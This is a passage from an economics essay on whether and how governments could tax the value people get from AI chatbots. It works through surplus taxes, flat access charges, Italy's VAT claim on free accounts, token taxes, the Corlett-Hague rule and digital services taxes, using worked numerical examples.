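The best test of the delay account uses firm records, because the account predicts which firms should recover first. Messer's article cites a 2025 Census Bureau working paper as confirming the J-curve in early industrial AI adoption. To rule out the possibility that AI's gains are small, researchers would also have to show that these firms later overtake similar firms that did not adopt AI, since a firm that wasted its money on AI would show the same initial dip.

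The most useful evidence on unmeasured gains would come from following the same households for several years. In the same survey, researchers could record how long people like the carer spend on paperwork and test with real money how much they value AI. They would also need to ask how much of the saved time goes into paid work, the part that produces tax revenue.

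## Whether consumer surplus can be taxed directly

The most direct way to share the carer's gain would be to work out each user's consumer surplus and tax a percentage of it, as income tax does with wages.

In theory this is an excellent tax. At a rate of 5%, the retired man would pay 10 cents a month, the student 75 cents and the carer $15. Nobody would have a reason to give up the chatbot, because the tax would always be smaller than the benefit. A flat fee of about $5, the average of these payments, would make the retired man give it up.

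### Assessing one user

The chatbot gives the carer no money to pay the tax. At 25%, she would owe $75 a month. She would pay up to $300 a month for the chatbot, so she could presumably find $75 by spending less on other things, but the bills would add up if the government taxed other free services too. In the 2017 survey, the median valuations of search, email and six other online categories totalled $32,252 a year, on which a 25% tax would be $8,063. Those are WTA figures, which income does not limit, so some households could owe more than they have.

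The tax office also cannot know that the carer's figure is $300. If she refused $50 in a choice experiment, officials would learn only that she wants more than $50. They could instead estimate her valuation from her characteristics. In the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the median valuation was $19.40 a month higher for Asian users and $9.40 higher for men, other things equal, and it rose with age. No government could defend a tax bill calculated that way. Frequency of use predicts valuations better, but the retired man might use his chatbot as often as the carer uses hers.

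Asking people for their valuations would not work either, because they would understate them to save tax. *Taxing Subjective Value* (Oh, 2026) describes an American insurance agent who won a company trip to New York for himself and his wife. When the tax authority treated the trip as income, he called himself "an entrapped 'organization man'" who had to attend. Oh suspects that most of the agent's colleagues would have protested too, including those who love New York.

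Researchers got honest answers about Facebook by carrying out some of the choices, and a government could try the same. Suppose each user declares a value d and pays tax on it at rate t. A share q of users, picked at random, then face a price drawn evenly between zero and R. Anyone whose declared value is below the price loses the chatbot for a month and receives the price. For a user whose true value is v, the declaration that pays best on average is

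d = v − tR/q

or zero if that is negative. Without a tax, honesty pays best. With a 25% tax, prices up to $500 and every user facing a draw, the carer does best to declare $175 instead of $300. The government would then collect about $44 from her and pay her $219 on average, and she would lose the chatbot 65% of the time. If only one user in 200 faced a draw, as in the Facebook study, everyone in the example would declare zero.

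### Whether equal treatment requires it

The argument for trying anyway is fairness. Suppose the carer's neighbor also looks after a disabled parent, earns an extra $300 a month and spends it on a helper who fills in the forms. The neighbor pays income tax on the $300, while the carer gets the same help from a chatbot and pays no tax on it.

Many tax scholars judge an income tax against a broad definition of income that seems to support this complaint. The U.S. Treasury's *Tax Expenditures FY2027* defines income as consumption plus the change in a person's net wealth, whether or not the person receives any cash. Help with forms is consumption under this definition, so leaving it out of taxable income looks like a tax break for the carer.

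But the definition, known as Haig-Simons income, measures both parts at market value, as *The Rise, Fall, and Survival of the Haig Simon* (2025) explains, and the market price of a free chatbot is zero. Even if an assessor used the $8 derived earlier from a paid plan, the definition would still exclude most of the carer's gain. Existing income taxes also ignore surplus. In Oh's example, Myu and Dave each buy a PlayStation for $500, though Myu would have paid $1,000 and Dave only $600. The tax system does not try to tax Myu on his larger gain. A government that taxed surplus on chatbots but not on games consoles would create a new inequality between people who enjoy different things.

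A high valuation can also reflect need. The carer values the chatbot 150 times as much as the retired man does because her father is disabled and she has a lot of paperwork. If her father's condition got worse, she would probably need the chatbot more and owe more tax. Most people think someone in her position should pay less.

A more modest version of the fairness argument is to tax benefits in kind at a market price where a good one exists. Governments have tried this with housing and workplace perks.

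### The Swiss tax on living in one's own home

The rent a homeowner saves by living in her own house is imputed income, which most countries do not tax. The U.S. Treasury's *2025 Tax Expenditures* (2026) puts the cost of leaving it untaxed in the United States at $151.6 billion for 2025, more than the cost of the lower tax rates on long-term capital gains.

Switzerland taxes homeowners on the rental value of the homes they live in. Each canton, or regional government, sets an assumed rent for the home and adds it to the owner's taxable income, and the owner can deduct mortgage interest and maintenance. According to Swissinfo's *Will Switzerland finally do away with imputed rental-value tax on homeowners?*, the aim is to keep a balance between owners and tenants, who pay rent out of taxed income. As a rule, the assumed rent should be at least 60% of the home's market rent.

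Suppose a flat would rent for 24,000 francs a year, so the canton counts 14,400 as the owner's income. An owner with a mortgage of 500,000 francs at 1.5% deducts 7,500 in interest and pays tax on 6,900. At 3% the interest is 15,000, so the flat lowers her taxable income by 600. A pensioner who has paid off the mortgage on a similar flat is taxed on the full 14,400, less maintenance. At a rate of 25% she owes up to 3,600 francs on income she never received in cash.

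Pensioners like her became the main argument against the tax. Owners in general also disliked paying to live in their own homes, and the homeowners' association called it a made-up tax, as Peter (2025) reports in *The end of the road for the controversial homeowner tax?*. The tax still survived for decades, and in 2012 voters rejected a proposal to exempt pensioners.

On September 28, 2025, Swiss voters approved a reform that abolishes the tax on imputed rent, by 57.7% according to the law firm Bär & Karrer (2025). The ballot paper did not mention imputed rent. People voted on whether cantons could introduce a special tax on second homes, and parliament had made the abolition conditional on a yes vote, as the Swiss government's *Federal Decree on Cantonal Property Taxes on Second Homes* explains. The tax ends with the 2029 tax year, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss imputed rental value to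 be abolished in 2029*. In November 2026, the government kept to that date when it proposed which costs owners may still deduct, as Kotas (2026) reports in *Eigenmietwert fällt weg*.

Because of the deductions, the tax raised surprisingly little. Switzerland's finance ministry, the Eidgenössisches Finanzdepartement, estimated in *Bundesbeschluss über die kantonalen Liegenschaftssteuern auf Zweitliegenschaften* (2025) that the reform would cost 1.8 billion francs a year at mortgage rates of 1.5%. At rates above about 3%, the state would gain from the reform because it would no longer have to allow the deductions. The ministry also expected much less paperwork, since owners and officials would stop arguing over whether an assumed rent was reasonable.

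The vote was not simply a verdict on taxing imputed income. Interest rates were low, so an estimated 80% of owners stood to gain from the reform, and the same electorate had declined to weaken the tax 13 years earlier. Still, housing is about the easiest case for such a tax, with three advantages that the carer's surplus from a chatbot lacks. Similar flats nearby have visible rents, nobody can hide a house, and an owner short of cash can borrow against the home or sell it.

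### Perks at work

Taxes on fringe benefits, such as a company car or a free flight, have lasted better, mainly because officials do not try to measure what a benefit is worth to the recipient. Under the American rule in eCFR's *Taxation of fringe benefits*, the taxable amount is what someone would have to pay for the benefit in an ordinary transaction between strangers, and the employee's perception of its value is "not relevant".

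The rule includes formulas for common cases. In one of its examples, an employee has a company car with an annual lease value of $9,250 and a chauffeur who costs $15,000. Private journeys make up 30% of the employee's trips and 20% of the chauffeur's time, so the employee adds $2,775 for the car and $3,000 for the chauffeur to his income. These amounts don't depend on whether he enjoys being driven. Many other benefits are exempt, including small perks and things that staff need for their work.

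The market price of a good can be far from its value to the person who receives it. In a 1937 case that Oh discusses, the manager of a luxury hotel in Hawaii lived there with his wife, and the tax authority wanted to tax him on the $7,845 a year that guests would have paid for the rooms and meals. That is about $190,000 in today's money, and few couples on a manager's salary would choose to spend that much on room and board. The court excluded the whole amount from his income because the hotel needed him on site.

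Oh proposes taxing only a floor, the minimum value that practically anyone would get from a benefit, as a compromise between taxing its full price and taxing nothing. For a free meal, he suggests $10. American law already does something similar with low-interest loans from employers. If the interest rate is below the federal government's borrowing rate, the employee pays tax on the difference, even if a bank would have charged her much more. A floor undertaxes some people but avoids overtaxing anyone, and Oh thinks overtaxing does more damage to trust in the system.

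For a free chatbot, the floor would be close to zero, since about a quarter of AI users would give up AI for a month for $1. If the government still set the floor at $1 a month, a 25% income tax would raise about $350 million a year from 115 million users, before subtracting the cost of collecting 25 cents a month from each.

The reason for taxing perks is also much weaker for free chatbots. If company cars were tax-free, employers would offer more cars and lower salaries, and the government would lose revenue. Nobody takes a pay cut in return for the free version of ChatGPT, because it is open to everyone. A paid plan that an employer provides and staff also use at home is closer to a company car. The plan has a market price and the employer keeps records, so the existing rules can cover it.

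### A $10 monthly charge

A government that cannot assess each user's surplus could charge every user the same amount. For example, it could require each user to pay $10 a month for access to AI chatbots, whichever ones they use and on top of any subscription. This differs from a tax that providers pay on each use.

The March 2026 survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues allows a rough estimate, if one assumes for now that people would pay as much to keep AI as they would accept to give it up. The median is $11.48 a month, there are 115.33 million users, and the published mean implies a slope of about 0.41. The steps are:

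share who stay = 1 / (1 + (10 / 11.48)^0.41) = 51.4%

number who pay = 51.4% × 115.33 million = 59.3 million

revenue = 59.3 million × $10 × 12 = $7.1 billion a year

The other 48.6%, or 56 million people, stop using AI. To find what they lose, take the area under the demand curve up to $10. It comes to $6.09 per user and counts each valuation only up to $10. Users who stay contribute $10 each, or $5.14 when averaged over all users. The remaining 95 cents comes from those who leave:

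surplus destroyed = ($6.09 − $5.14) × 115.33 million × 12 = $1.3 billion a year

Splitting the leavers by how much they value AI gives the same total and shows where the loss comes from.

| Monthly value to the user | People who leave | Average value | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 | 31.0 million | $0.24 | $0.09 billion |
| $1 to $5 | 16.9 million | $2.55 | $0.52 billion |
| $5 to $10 | 8.1 million | $7.25 | $0.70 billion |
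| All leavers | 56.0 million | $1.95 | $1.31 billion |

More than half of the people who stop using AI because of the charge lose little, and most of the loss falls on the 8 million who value AI at just under the charge. For each dollar raised, users lose another 18 cents that nobody receives. The true deadweight loss also depends on the providers, who save on computing when people leave but earn less from advertising.

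A perfect tax on surplus could raise the same $7.1 billion at a rate of 4.1% without losing any users. The flat charge takes two-thirds of the student's surplus and 3% of the carer's.

### Why the estimate is optimistic

The charge depends on willingness to pay (WTP), which is usually lower than the willingness to accept (WTA) that the survey measured. Earlier, the survey's total was converted using fractions of a half and a seventh. If everyone's WTP were those fractions of their WTA, the results would change as follows.

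| WTP as a fraction of WTA | Users who pay | Revenue | Loss, at what leavers would pay | Loss, at what leavers would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 51% | $7.1 billion | $1.3 billion | $1.3 billion |
| One half | 44% | $6.1 billion | $1.4 billion | $2.7 billion |
| One seventh | 32% | $4.5 billion | $1.3 billion | $9.3 billion |

Revenue falls by more than a third in the worst case. The loss to users depends on whether the right measure of AI's value is what they would pay to keep it or what they would accept to give it up. Someone who would pay $8 a month for AI but would want $56 to give it up will stop using it if the charge exceeds $8, and loses $8 by the first measure or $56 by the second. By the second measure, the charge destroys twice as much value as it raises in revenue.

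Revenue could also fall short of the estimate if people avoid the charge by running a free model on their own computer or relying on the AI answers inside a search engine. But if the hypothetical question understated AI users' willingness to pay by a factor of 3.5, as it did Facebook users' valuations, 64% would pay and revenue would rise to $8.8 billion.

The curve should not be used to choose the size of the charge. Raising the charge by 1% never drives away more than 0.41% of those who pay, so revenue always goes up:

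| Monthly charge | Users who pay | Revenue per year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 59 million | $7 billion |
| $100 | 34 million | $40 billion |
| $500 | 20 million | $121 billion |
| $10,000 | 6.8 million | $812 billion |

The last row implies that 6.8 million Americans would each pay $120,000 a year for chatbots, which is absurd. The survey tested no price above $500, and at $500 the curve already overstates how many users would refuse. The steeper curve that matches the actual refusals gives almost the same revenue from a $10 charge ($7.2 billion) and a somewhat larger loss ($1.6 billion). But on that curve, too, revenue keeps rising however high the charge. The $10 estimate is usable because the survey included that price and it is close to the median, where the two curves nearly agree.

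### Surplus estimates as evidence

Choosing between taxes is less demanding than assessing the carer, since lawmakers need to know only roughly how a whole population would respond.

The same curve can compare a $10 charge with a $1 charge. At $1, about 31 million people leave, the government raises $1.0 billion, and users lose 9 cents for each dollar raised, compared with 18 cents at $10. But the $1 charge drives away more than half as many people as the $10 charge while raising a seventh as much money. Tax records could not have shown this, because no such charge exists. A trial with real payments would give better numbers than the survey, but the survey results are reason enough to be wary of a charge that falls on people who barely use AI.

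Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find in their survey that income is only weakly related to how much people value AI. A flat charge of $120 a year would take a larger share of income from poor users than from rich ones, with no sign that poor users gain more from AI.

The risk is that people mistake the $172 billion total for money that AI companies have and could pay in tax.

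## Taxing the use of AI services

A government that cannot assess the carer's surplus could tax her use of the chatbot instead. VAT would raise nothing, because it is a percentage of the price and the chatbot is free.

Officials have three ways around this. They can value whatever the user gives in return, such as personal data, and charge VAT on that value. They can charge a fixed amount per unit of use, which applies at any price. Or they can leave the free service untaxed and put a higher tax on things people buy to use with it.

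### Italy's claim that free accounts are a barter

Italy is demanding VAT on free accounts at Facebook, Instagram, X and LinkedIn. The case against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began at the request of the European Public Prosecutor's Office and covers 2015 to 2021, according to *Internet services in exchange for user data* (Cardone, 2023).

EU law charges VAT on services that a business supplies in return for something, which need not be money. If a plumber mends a baker's oven in exchange for a wedding cake, both owe VAT on the swap. Ashurst's *The EU VAT Committee's response to Italy on “Free” Tech services* explains that the Italian tax authorities see registration on a platform in the same way. In their view, the user provides personal data in exchange for access, so the platform should have charged VAT.

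Italy is claiming €887.6 million from Meta, about €140 million from LinkedIn and €12.5 million from X. Prosecutors say Meta failed to report about €4 billion of revenue, according to VATupdate (2025). Italy's 22% VAT on that amount is roughly the sum claimed from Meta. Spread over seven years, the Meta claim is €127 million a year, or a little over €2 per Italian resident. The median American user in the 2017 survey wanted $453 to give up Facebook for a year, so even if Italy won in full, it would collect very little of what users gain.

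The claim is small because the tax base excludes the benefit to users. Ashurst says the base should be the provider's cost of supplying the service, while danovky.cz's *Italy* reports that it should be the value of the data. For the three users' chatbot, the cost is $3 a month, so VAT at 22% would be 66 cents. Valuing the data and attention at $3.40, as in the barter method for GDP, would raise the tax to 75 cents. Either way, the provider would have to pay the tax itself, because the service is free to users and has no price to add VAT to. Shoppers already pay VAT on the $4.50 of advertising built into the price of toothpaste and insurance, so the new tax would fall partly on the same money.

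### The EU VAT Committee's view

The EU VAT Committee, which advises on how to apply VAT rules, considered the question in 2018 after a request from Germany. Its *Guidelines resulting from the 111th meeting of 30 November 2018* (2019) record a unanimous view that a free online service is not taxable if every user gets it on the same terms, however much data they provide. In that case, the data lacks the "direct link" to the service that a price would have. The guidelines do not bind member states, and the tax advisory firm WTS doubts the reasoning. It suggests that the payment could be the user's permission to use the data, whatever its quantity or quality.

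The European Commission returned to the question in November 2025, in a working paper that asks the committee for its opinion on Italy's argument. It distinguishes three cases:

| Terms of the service | VAT position in the working paper |
|---|---|
| Everyone gets the same free service | Not taxable |
| Users who restrict their data get fewer features | Possibly taxable, case by case, but hard to value |
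| Users pay a fee | Taxable on the fee |

Alvarez & Marsal's *Data as Consideration* concludes that the paper significantly weakens Italy's position, because most large platforms give everyone the same service. The paper also rejects valuing the data by what subscribers pay, since a subscriber may be paying to avoid advertisements and still be giving up the same data.

A chatbot company could fall in either of the first two rows. On this reasoning, it owes nothing if it offers the same free version to people who refuse to let it train on their conversations. If it gives twice as many messages to people who agree, the link is much easier to show. Companies can therefore avoid the tax by changing their settings, and Ashurst advises them to separate features from data choices where they can.

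Earlier disputes of this kind ended in settlements, but Meta, X and LinkedIn all appealed to a first-instance tax court in July 2025, as Crouse (2025) reports in *Meta 'Strongly Disagrees' That It Owes Italy $1.03B in Taxes*. The proceedings could take up to ten years, according to VATupdate (2025). Much more than the €1 billion is at stake, because many other businesses exchange free access for data, including the airlines, supermarkets and publishers mentioned in heise online's *Meta, X and LinkedIn defend themselves against Italy's tax demands*.

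In November 2026 an advocate general, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, argued that a social network cannot be called "free" if users have to supply personal data. Baldari (2026), in *Un Social network non può dirsi "gratuito"*, notes that the opinion does not bind the judges. Even if they agree, Italy would still have to show how much the data is worth.

### From the bit tax to the token tax

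A per-unit tax avoids the problem of valuation. In the 1990s the economists Arthur Cordell and Luc Soete promoted a "bit tax", a tiny charge on each unit of digital information sent over a network. They expected trade in physical goods to give way to trade in information, which governments did not know how to tax. The European Commission preferred to extend VAT to electronic commerce.

France's National Assembly recently revived the idea of a bit tax by approving an amendment to the 2027 budget that would charge 5.5 cents for each gigabyte sent to users, as Maci (2026) reports in *Francia, primo sì alla "tassa sul traffico Internet"*. The tax is meant to raise €10 billion a year from streaming and gaming companies. That would require taxing about 180 billion gigabytes a year, or roughly 2,700 for every person in France.

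The weakness of any bit tax is that the amount of data is a poor measure of its value. A five-gigabyte high-definition film would incur 27.5 cents of tax. A thousand long chatbot answers take up only about six megabytes and would incur a thirtieth of a cent in total. Even if those answers spared the carer ten hours of paperwork, the tax on the film would still be over 800 times as high.

A token tax is based on something closer to the work an AI model does. Tokens are the small pieces of data, often words or parts of words, that the model reads or produces. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and Tom Steyer, then a candidate for governor of California, have both proposed a token tax. Steyer wanted to charge large AI companies "a fraction of a cent" for every unit of data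 they process and put the revenue into a public investment fund.

He gave no exact rate, but the rate matters a great deal. If a unit means one token, a tax of a hundredth of a cent per unit comes to $100 per million tokens. If each of the three chatbot users uses a million tokens a month, and processing them costs the provider $1 per user, the tax would be a hundred times the cost of the service.

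The term "token tax" also covers charges on the sale of tokens, which work differently. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) suggest applying VAT to AI services that consumers buy, which would tax subscriptions but not free versions. They also describe a fee per thousand words, which would apply to both.

### Who would pay, and what happens to free versions

The provider would normally send the tax to the government, but who bears the cost depends on how the provider responds. In the example, advertisers pay $1.50 a month for each free user and processing costs $1, so the provider keeps 50 cents per user.

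| Tax per million tokens | Provider's response | Monthly revenue from three users | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cents | Keeps the free version and earns less | $0.90 | None |
| $1 | Halves everyone's usage limit | $1.50 | Less help, which hurts the carer most |
| $1 | Replaces the free version with a $5 plan | $2.00 | The retired man leaves, and users lose $12 of surplus |

In the last row, the student and the carer pay a total of $10, and the retired man loses a service worth $2 to him. The provider would need only another 50 cents per user to cover the tax and keep some advertising, but collecting 50 cents a month by card is hardly worthwhile. Free versions may therefore disappear even when the tax is much smaller than the lowest practical price.

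Actual free versions probably have less room to absorb a tax than the one in the example, since ChatGPT's advertising brings in only about 9 cents a month per weekly user. OpenAI might pay a small token tax itself as a cost of attracting subscribers, but it could also lower its message limits, since free users could not easily tell that the tax was the reason.

Providers could raise prices more easily to cover a general tax than any one of them could alone. When one company raises its price, subscribers can switch to a rival, but if every provider passes on a tax, the only cheaper option is a free version.

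A tax on consumer subscriptions alone would currently raise little. The earlier estimates put American consumers' spending on AI at $1.4 billion to $7 billion a year, so a 20% tax would raise $0.3 billion to $1.4 billion if no one cancelled. The flat $10 monthly access charge would raise several billion dollars but drive away tens of millions of users.

### Why business use should be exempt

Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing consumers' use of AI and not businesses' use. Steyer's campaign took the opposite position, saying that his tax would apply to "large-scale corporate AI use — not consumers". Taxing businesses looks like an easy way to raise revenue because they pay for much more AI than consumers do.

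Their reason comes from the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed in 1971 that a government raising revenue should generally tax what households consume and avoid taxes that change how firms produce things. Suppose a translation agency can produce a manual with $40 of AI services and $50 of human checking, or with $95 of human work alone. It uses AI, which saves $5. A 20% tax on AI raises the cost of that method to $98, so the agency goes back to human work. The government collects nothing from the tax, and the manual takes $5 more in resources to produce. A tax on the finished manual would have left the cheaper method in use.

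Taxes on business inputs also accumulate. If a software company pays a token tax and sells its program to an accountant who also pays one, her client's bill includes both taxes. Michel (2026), in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that the hidden tax varies with the number of stages in production. Firms can therefore save money by doing more work in-house, even when a supplier would do it better.

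VAT deals with this by letting businesses reclaim the tax on what they buy, and a token tax could do the same. But business use is hard to tell from private use. Nearly half of the AI users in the valuation survey use AI for their jobs, many presumably on personal accounts. A freelance translator with a $20 plan can show an invoice and reclaim the tax. An employee who uses a free chatbot to draft a report has no invoice, so a per-token charge on free accounts would still tax some production. Sorting conversations into work and leisure would be worse, because officials would have to read them.

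The case for exempting business assumes that the tax is meant to raise revenue. Some economists have a separate reason for taxing AI that replaces workers: to steer companies towards tools that help workers. Korinek and Lockwood accept that steering companies this way can justify some loss of efficiency when redistribution is costly, but only while human labor still has substantial economic value.

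### Models that run at home

Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Suppose the carer's nephew installs one on her laptop. She then has no account or provider, and she buys nothing when she asks a question. Her tokens are processed only on her own computer, so a government could count them only by monitoring private machines, which would be an extreme step to collect a dollar a month.

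This limits how high the tax can be. Few people would set up a model at home to save $1 a month, but more would do so to save $20, and some of them would end up with a worse model than the one they had been using. Firms have a stronger reason to switch because they process far more tokens and can run an open-weight model on rented servers. The tax office could see the rental payment but might not see the token count.

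A provider that operates from abroad is easier to tax than a model that people run at home. EU countries already charge VAT on electronic services sold to consumers according to where the consumer lives, so a company cannot avoid VAT on its European subscriptions by moving its servers. When a model runs at home, only the equipment and the electricity remain taxable.

### Corlett and Hague's rule

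In 1953, W. J. Corlett and D. C. Hague studied a government that can tax goods but not leisure. If it taxes all goods equally, people work too little because their leisure is untaxed. Corlett and Hague showed that the government can reduce this damage by taxing goods that people use with leisure at a higher rate than goods that replace it.

Korinek and Lockwood apply the same reasoning to anything a government cannot tax, including the time people spend on unpaid work at home. A household can wash dishes with a machine, which mostly uses taxed goods, or by hand, which mostly uses untaxed time. An equal tax on all goods therefore pushes people towards washing by hand. A higher tax on goods that go with time-intensive activities partly makes up for the lack of a tax on time.

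With two taxed goods and one untaxed one, the standard form of the rule is

t₁ / t₂ = (e₁₁ + e₂₂ + e₁₀) / (e₁₁ + e₂₂ + e₂₀)

Here t is the tax as a share of the price the buyer pays. Each e is the percentage change in purchases of a good when a price rises by 1% and buyers receive enough money to stay equally well off. The first subscript is the good bought and the second is the good whose price rises, with 0 for the untaxed good. If good 1 is a complement of the untaxed good, e₁₀ is negative, which raises the tax on good 1.

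Suppose the carer's household spends $30 a month on a phone and data plan and $70 on a paid helper. The untaxed good is her own time, which she spends on forms with the free chatbot, and its price is the wage she could earn instead. The data plan is a complement of that time and the helper is a substitute for it. Let e₁₁ and e₂₂ both be −1, e₁₀ be −0.4 and e₂₀ be +0.4. Then

t₁ / t₂ = (−2 − 0.4) / (−2 + 0.4) = 1.5

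so the tax on the data plan should be one and a half times the tax on the helper.

| | Tax on data plan | Tax on helper | Revenue | Value destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | 10% ($3.00) | 10% ($7.00) | $10 | 8 cents |
| Corlett and Hague's rule | 13% ($3.91) | 8.7% ($6.09) | $10 | 4 cents |

Revenue is the same, ignoring small changes in what she buys, but the tax now gives her less reason to replace the helper with her own unpaid time. The rule raises money from other purchases with less damage, but it does not collect the $300 she gains from the chatbot, and the improvement in this example is only 4 cents a month.

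Finding a good complement for a chatbot is difficult. People also use phones and data plans for calls, maps and films, so a higher tax on them would fall on many who never use AI. A tax on gigabytes would suit free video much better, because video uses a lot of data and text uses hardly any. For models that run at home, the closest complement is a powerful graphics chip, but gamers and designers buy those too.

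The rule also counts against token taxes. A paid plan is a substitute for the free version, not a complement, so a high tax on paid plans pushes people towards the free version. If the free version cannot be taxed, the rule is a reason to tax paid plans less than other goods, whereas a special percentage tax on AI subscriptions taxes them more.

### Why the rule may matter more as wages shrink

Most tax economists today recommend taxing most goods at roughly equal rates. Korinek and Lockwood explain that taxes on wages and spending both discourage work, which limits how high governments should set them. At moderate rates, untaxed goods cause little distortion, and correcting it would hardly justify a more complicated tax system.

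They expect this to change if AI takes over most paid work. In their model, the most a government can raise from taxing wages, as a share of national output, is

s / (1 + εs)

where s is labor's share of output and ε measures how strongly people's hours of work respond to their pay. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 50% of output when labor's share is two-thirds, but only 18% when it is one-fifth.

Governments would then rely more on consumption taxes, which people who live on wealth also pay when they spend it. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that raising all current US tax revenue this way would require a tax of about 37.5% added to prices. With fewer people working, discouraging work would matter less, so the best rates could be even higher.

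Untaxed goods are a more serious problem when tax rates are high, because the value a tax destroys rises roughly with the square of the rate. If the rates in the carer's example were five times as high, the loss would be 25 times as large, about $2 a month with equal rates and $1.09 under Corlett and Hague's rule. The rule would then save 91 cents a month instead of 4. Governments can reduce this kind of distortion by varying tax rates between goods, but that does little to reduce how much taxes discourage work.

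This argument depends on labor's share of income falling a long way. Michel argues that it has not, and that labor's share of American income after taxes and depreciation is close to its long-run average of 69%. Korinek and Lockwood present the fall as a scenario and admit that they cannot predict which distortions will matter most. Their argument supports improving consumption taxes now, but it doesn't yet justify a special tax on data plans.

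### Objections from the critics

Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a think tank, doubts that anyone can define the base of a token tax. Bloomberg Government quotes him asking how one would identify a single token in a digital world where things can be rearranged endlessly. Providers already count tokens, and Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* notes that developers and users sometimes price computing by the token. But those counts may not work for a tax, because each developer decides how its model divides text into tokens and could cut its tax by using longer ones. A charge per word would be harder to manipulate, though it would not cover images. Taxing a percentage of sales would avoid the need to count but would miss free use.

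Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favors lower taxes, objects that companies would pass the tax on to consumers and that it would be regressive, taking a larger share of income from the poor. The survey gives him some support, because it found only a weak link between income and how much people value AI.

Lockwood replies that governments can exempt people below a certain income, although he concedes that this has little political support. He and Korinek also suggest offsetting the burden with transfers, or taxing each person's total spending at rates that rise with it. These measures work much better for a broad consumption tax than for a token tax. Suppose one household spends $20,000 a year and another spends $200,000. A 20% tax on all their spending raises $44,000, and if each household receives half, the poorer one ends up $18,000 ahead. If each instead pays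 $60 a year in token tax and gets $60 back, neither gains. A token tax redistributes mainly from heavy users of AI to light users.

Bray, Michel and Reason warn that taxing AI would slow innovation. Michel adds that taxes on AI equipment would lower investment and eventually wages, and that the tax base is too small and too mobile. An optimistic forecast he cites puts AI spending at $1.4 trillion next year, and even a 100% tax on it would not cover the US federal deficit. Reason compares a tax on computing with a tax on cigarettes and argues that governments should not want people to use AI less.

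Korinek and Lockwood (2026) agree with much of this, writing in *The future of tax policy* that taxing computing hardware would be "like taxing steel during the industrial revolution". Korinek holds an unpaid advisory position at Anthropic, which had no input into the article, but committed opponents of AI taxes make the same argument. Reason regards taxing AI services at the point of final consumption as a more moderate option, if labor income ever falls enough to require a change. The innovation objection therefore counts heavily against Steyer's tax on corporate use and much less against a tax on consumers. A consumer tax can still reduce investment because it shrinks the market for new products, but VAT on any other product does the same.

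The remaining disagreement is over whether AI should have its own tax. Bray would instead extend ordinary VAT to digital services that existing laws do not yet cover. Even a perfect VAT would miss free versions, but for paid plans he has the better case. About 170 countries already have a VAT, the rules for refunding businesses exist, and an equal rate does not single out AI. But the United States has no VAT, and its state sales taxes do not cover every digital service.

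## Taxing or owning the companies that provide AI

Providers turn part of what users gain from AI into money through subscriptions, advertising and data, and a government can tax that money without knowing what a chatbot is worth to its users. It can tax the provider's revenue, data or profit, or own part of the company, but none of these methods captures the surplus that users keep.

### Digital services taxes

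A digital services tax (DST) taxes large platforms' revenue from users in a country, regardless of profit. *Taxing the Matchmakers* (Cole 2026) describes the French version, which charges 3% on revenue from targeted advertising and from "intermediation", which means running a website or app where users deal with one another, such as a marketplace. The tax applies only to groups with more than €750 million of such revenue worldwide and more than €25 million in France.

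A chatbot company would owe the French tax on advertisements that it targets with users' data, but apparently not on subscriptions, which fit neither category that the tax covers. The 3% tax on the three users' chatbot would be 13.5 cents a month, from $4.50 in advertising revenue. OpenAI was earning about $1 billion a year from advertising in August 2026, so the same rate would raise about $30 million a year if every country charged it. Taxing OpenAI's consumer subscriptions too would add about $450 million.

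The EU may soon have its own digital services tax (DST). António Costa, president of the European Council, proposed a 3% tax on November 21, 2026, to help fund the EU's 2028–2034 budget, according to *#數位稅 新聞*, a page from the Taiwanese news site 鉅亨網. EconoTimes' *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034* reports that the tax would apply to companies with at least €50 million of digital-services revenue in the EU and more than €750 million worldwide, and that negotiators aim to discuss a directive in 2027. An industry association urged EU leaders to reject the plan, as Peters (2026) reports in *Digital Services Tax*. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, replied in December that the tax was a trivial amount for the companies.

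The main obstacle is American opposition. In April, President Donald Trump threatened Britain with a "big tariff" over its digital services tax, and in June he threatened a 100% tariff on any country planning such a tax (Lacey, 2026, *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious*). A country that exports a lot to the United States could easily lose more from a tariff than a 3% tax on advertising would raise.

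### Rent from a country's users

Governments usually defend DSTs by saying that users "create value" for platforms, which critics dismiss as a metaphor. Cui and Hashimzade (2019), in *The Digital Services Tax as a Tax on Location-Specific Rent*, give the idea a more exact meaning. They argue that platforms earn economic rent (income above what is needed to bring an activity about) from particular countries, much as oil companies earn it from particular oil fields, and that a DST resembles the royalty an oil company pays on its sales.

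Suppose a woman in France searches for a hotel, and an Italian hotelier pays €1 for her click. Running the search on servers in Ireland costs the search company 10 cents, which leaves 90 cents. Cui and Hashimzade would attribute the 90 cents to France if two conditions hold. First, the search engine hasn't changed the hotelier's own costs, so the extra profit he hopes for comes from French demand. Second, serving France doesn't stop the search company from using the same technology elsewhere.

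A site that lets property owners rent out spare rooms makes its money by bringing new rooms to the market, so the researchers attribute its profit to the country where the rooms are rather than the user's country. Whether they attribute profit to the country of the users or of the rooms, they do not attribute it to the country that invented the technology. If American companies supply AI to the whole world, the United States would have the first claim only on what they earn from Americans.

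This matters most to countries without AI companies. If AI replaces workers, these countries lose income tax and have no large AI profits to tax instead. Cui and Hashimzade argue that a government may claim a tax base even when its citizens get a service free, if their attention or data makes the company's profits possible. But the company still has to make money from them somewhere. A government could use this argument to justify taxing the advertising revenue from the carer's chatbot, but it would still have no way to tax her $300.

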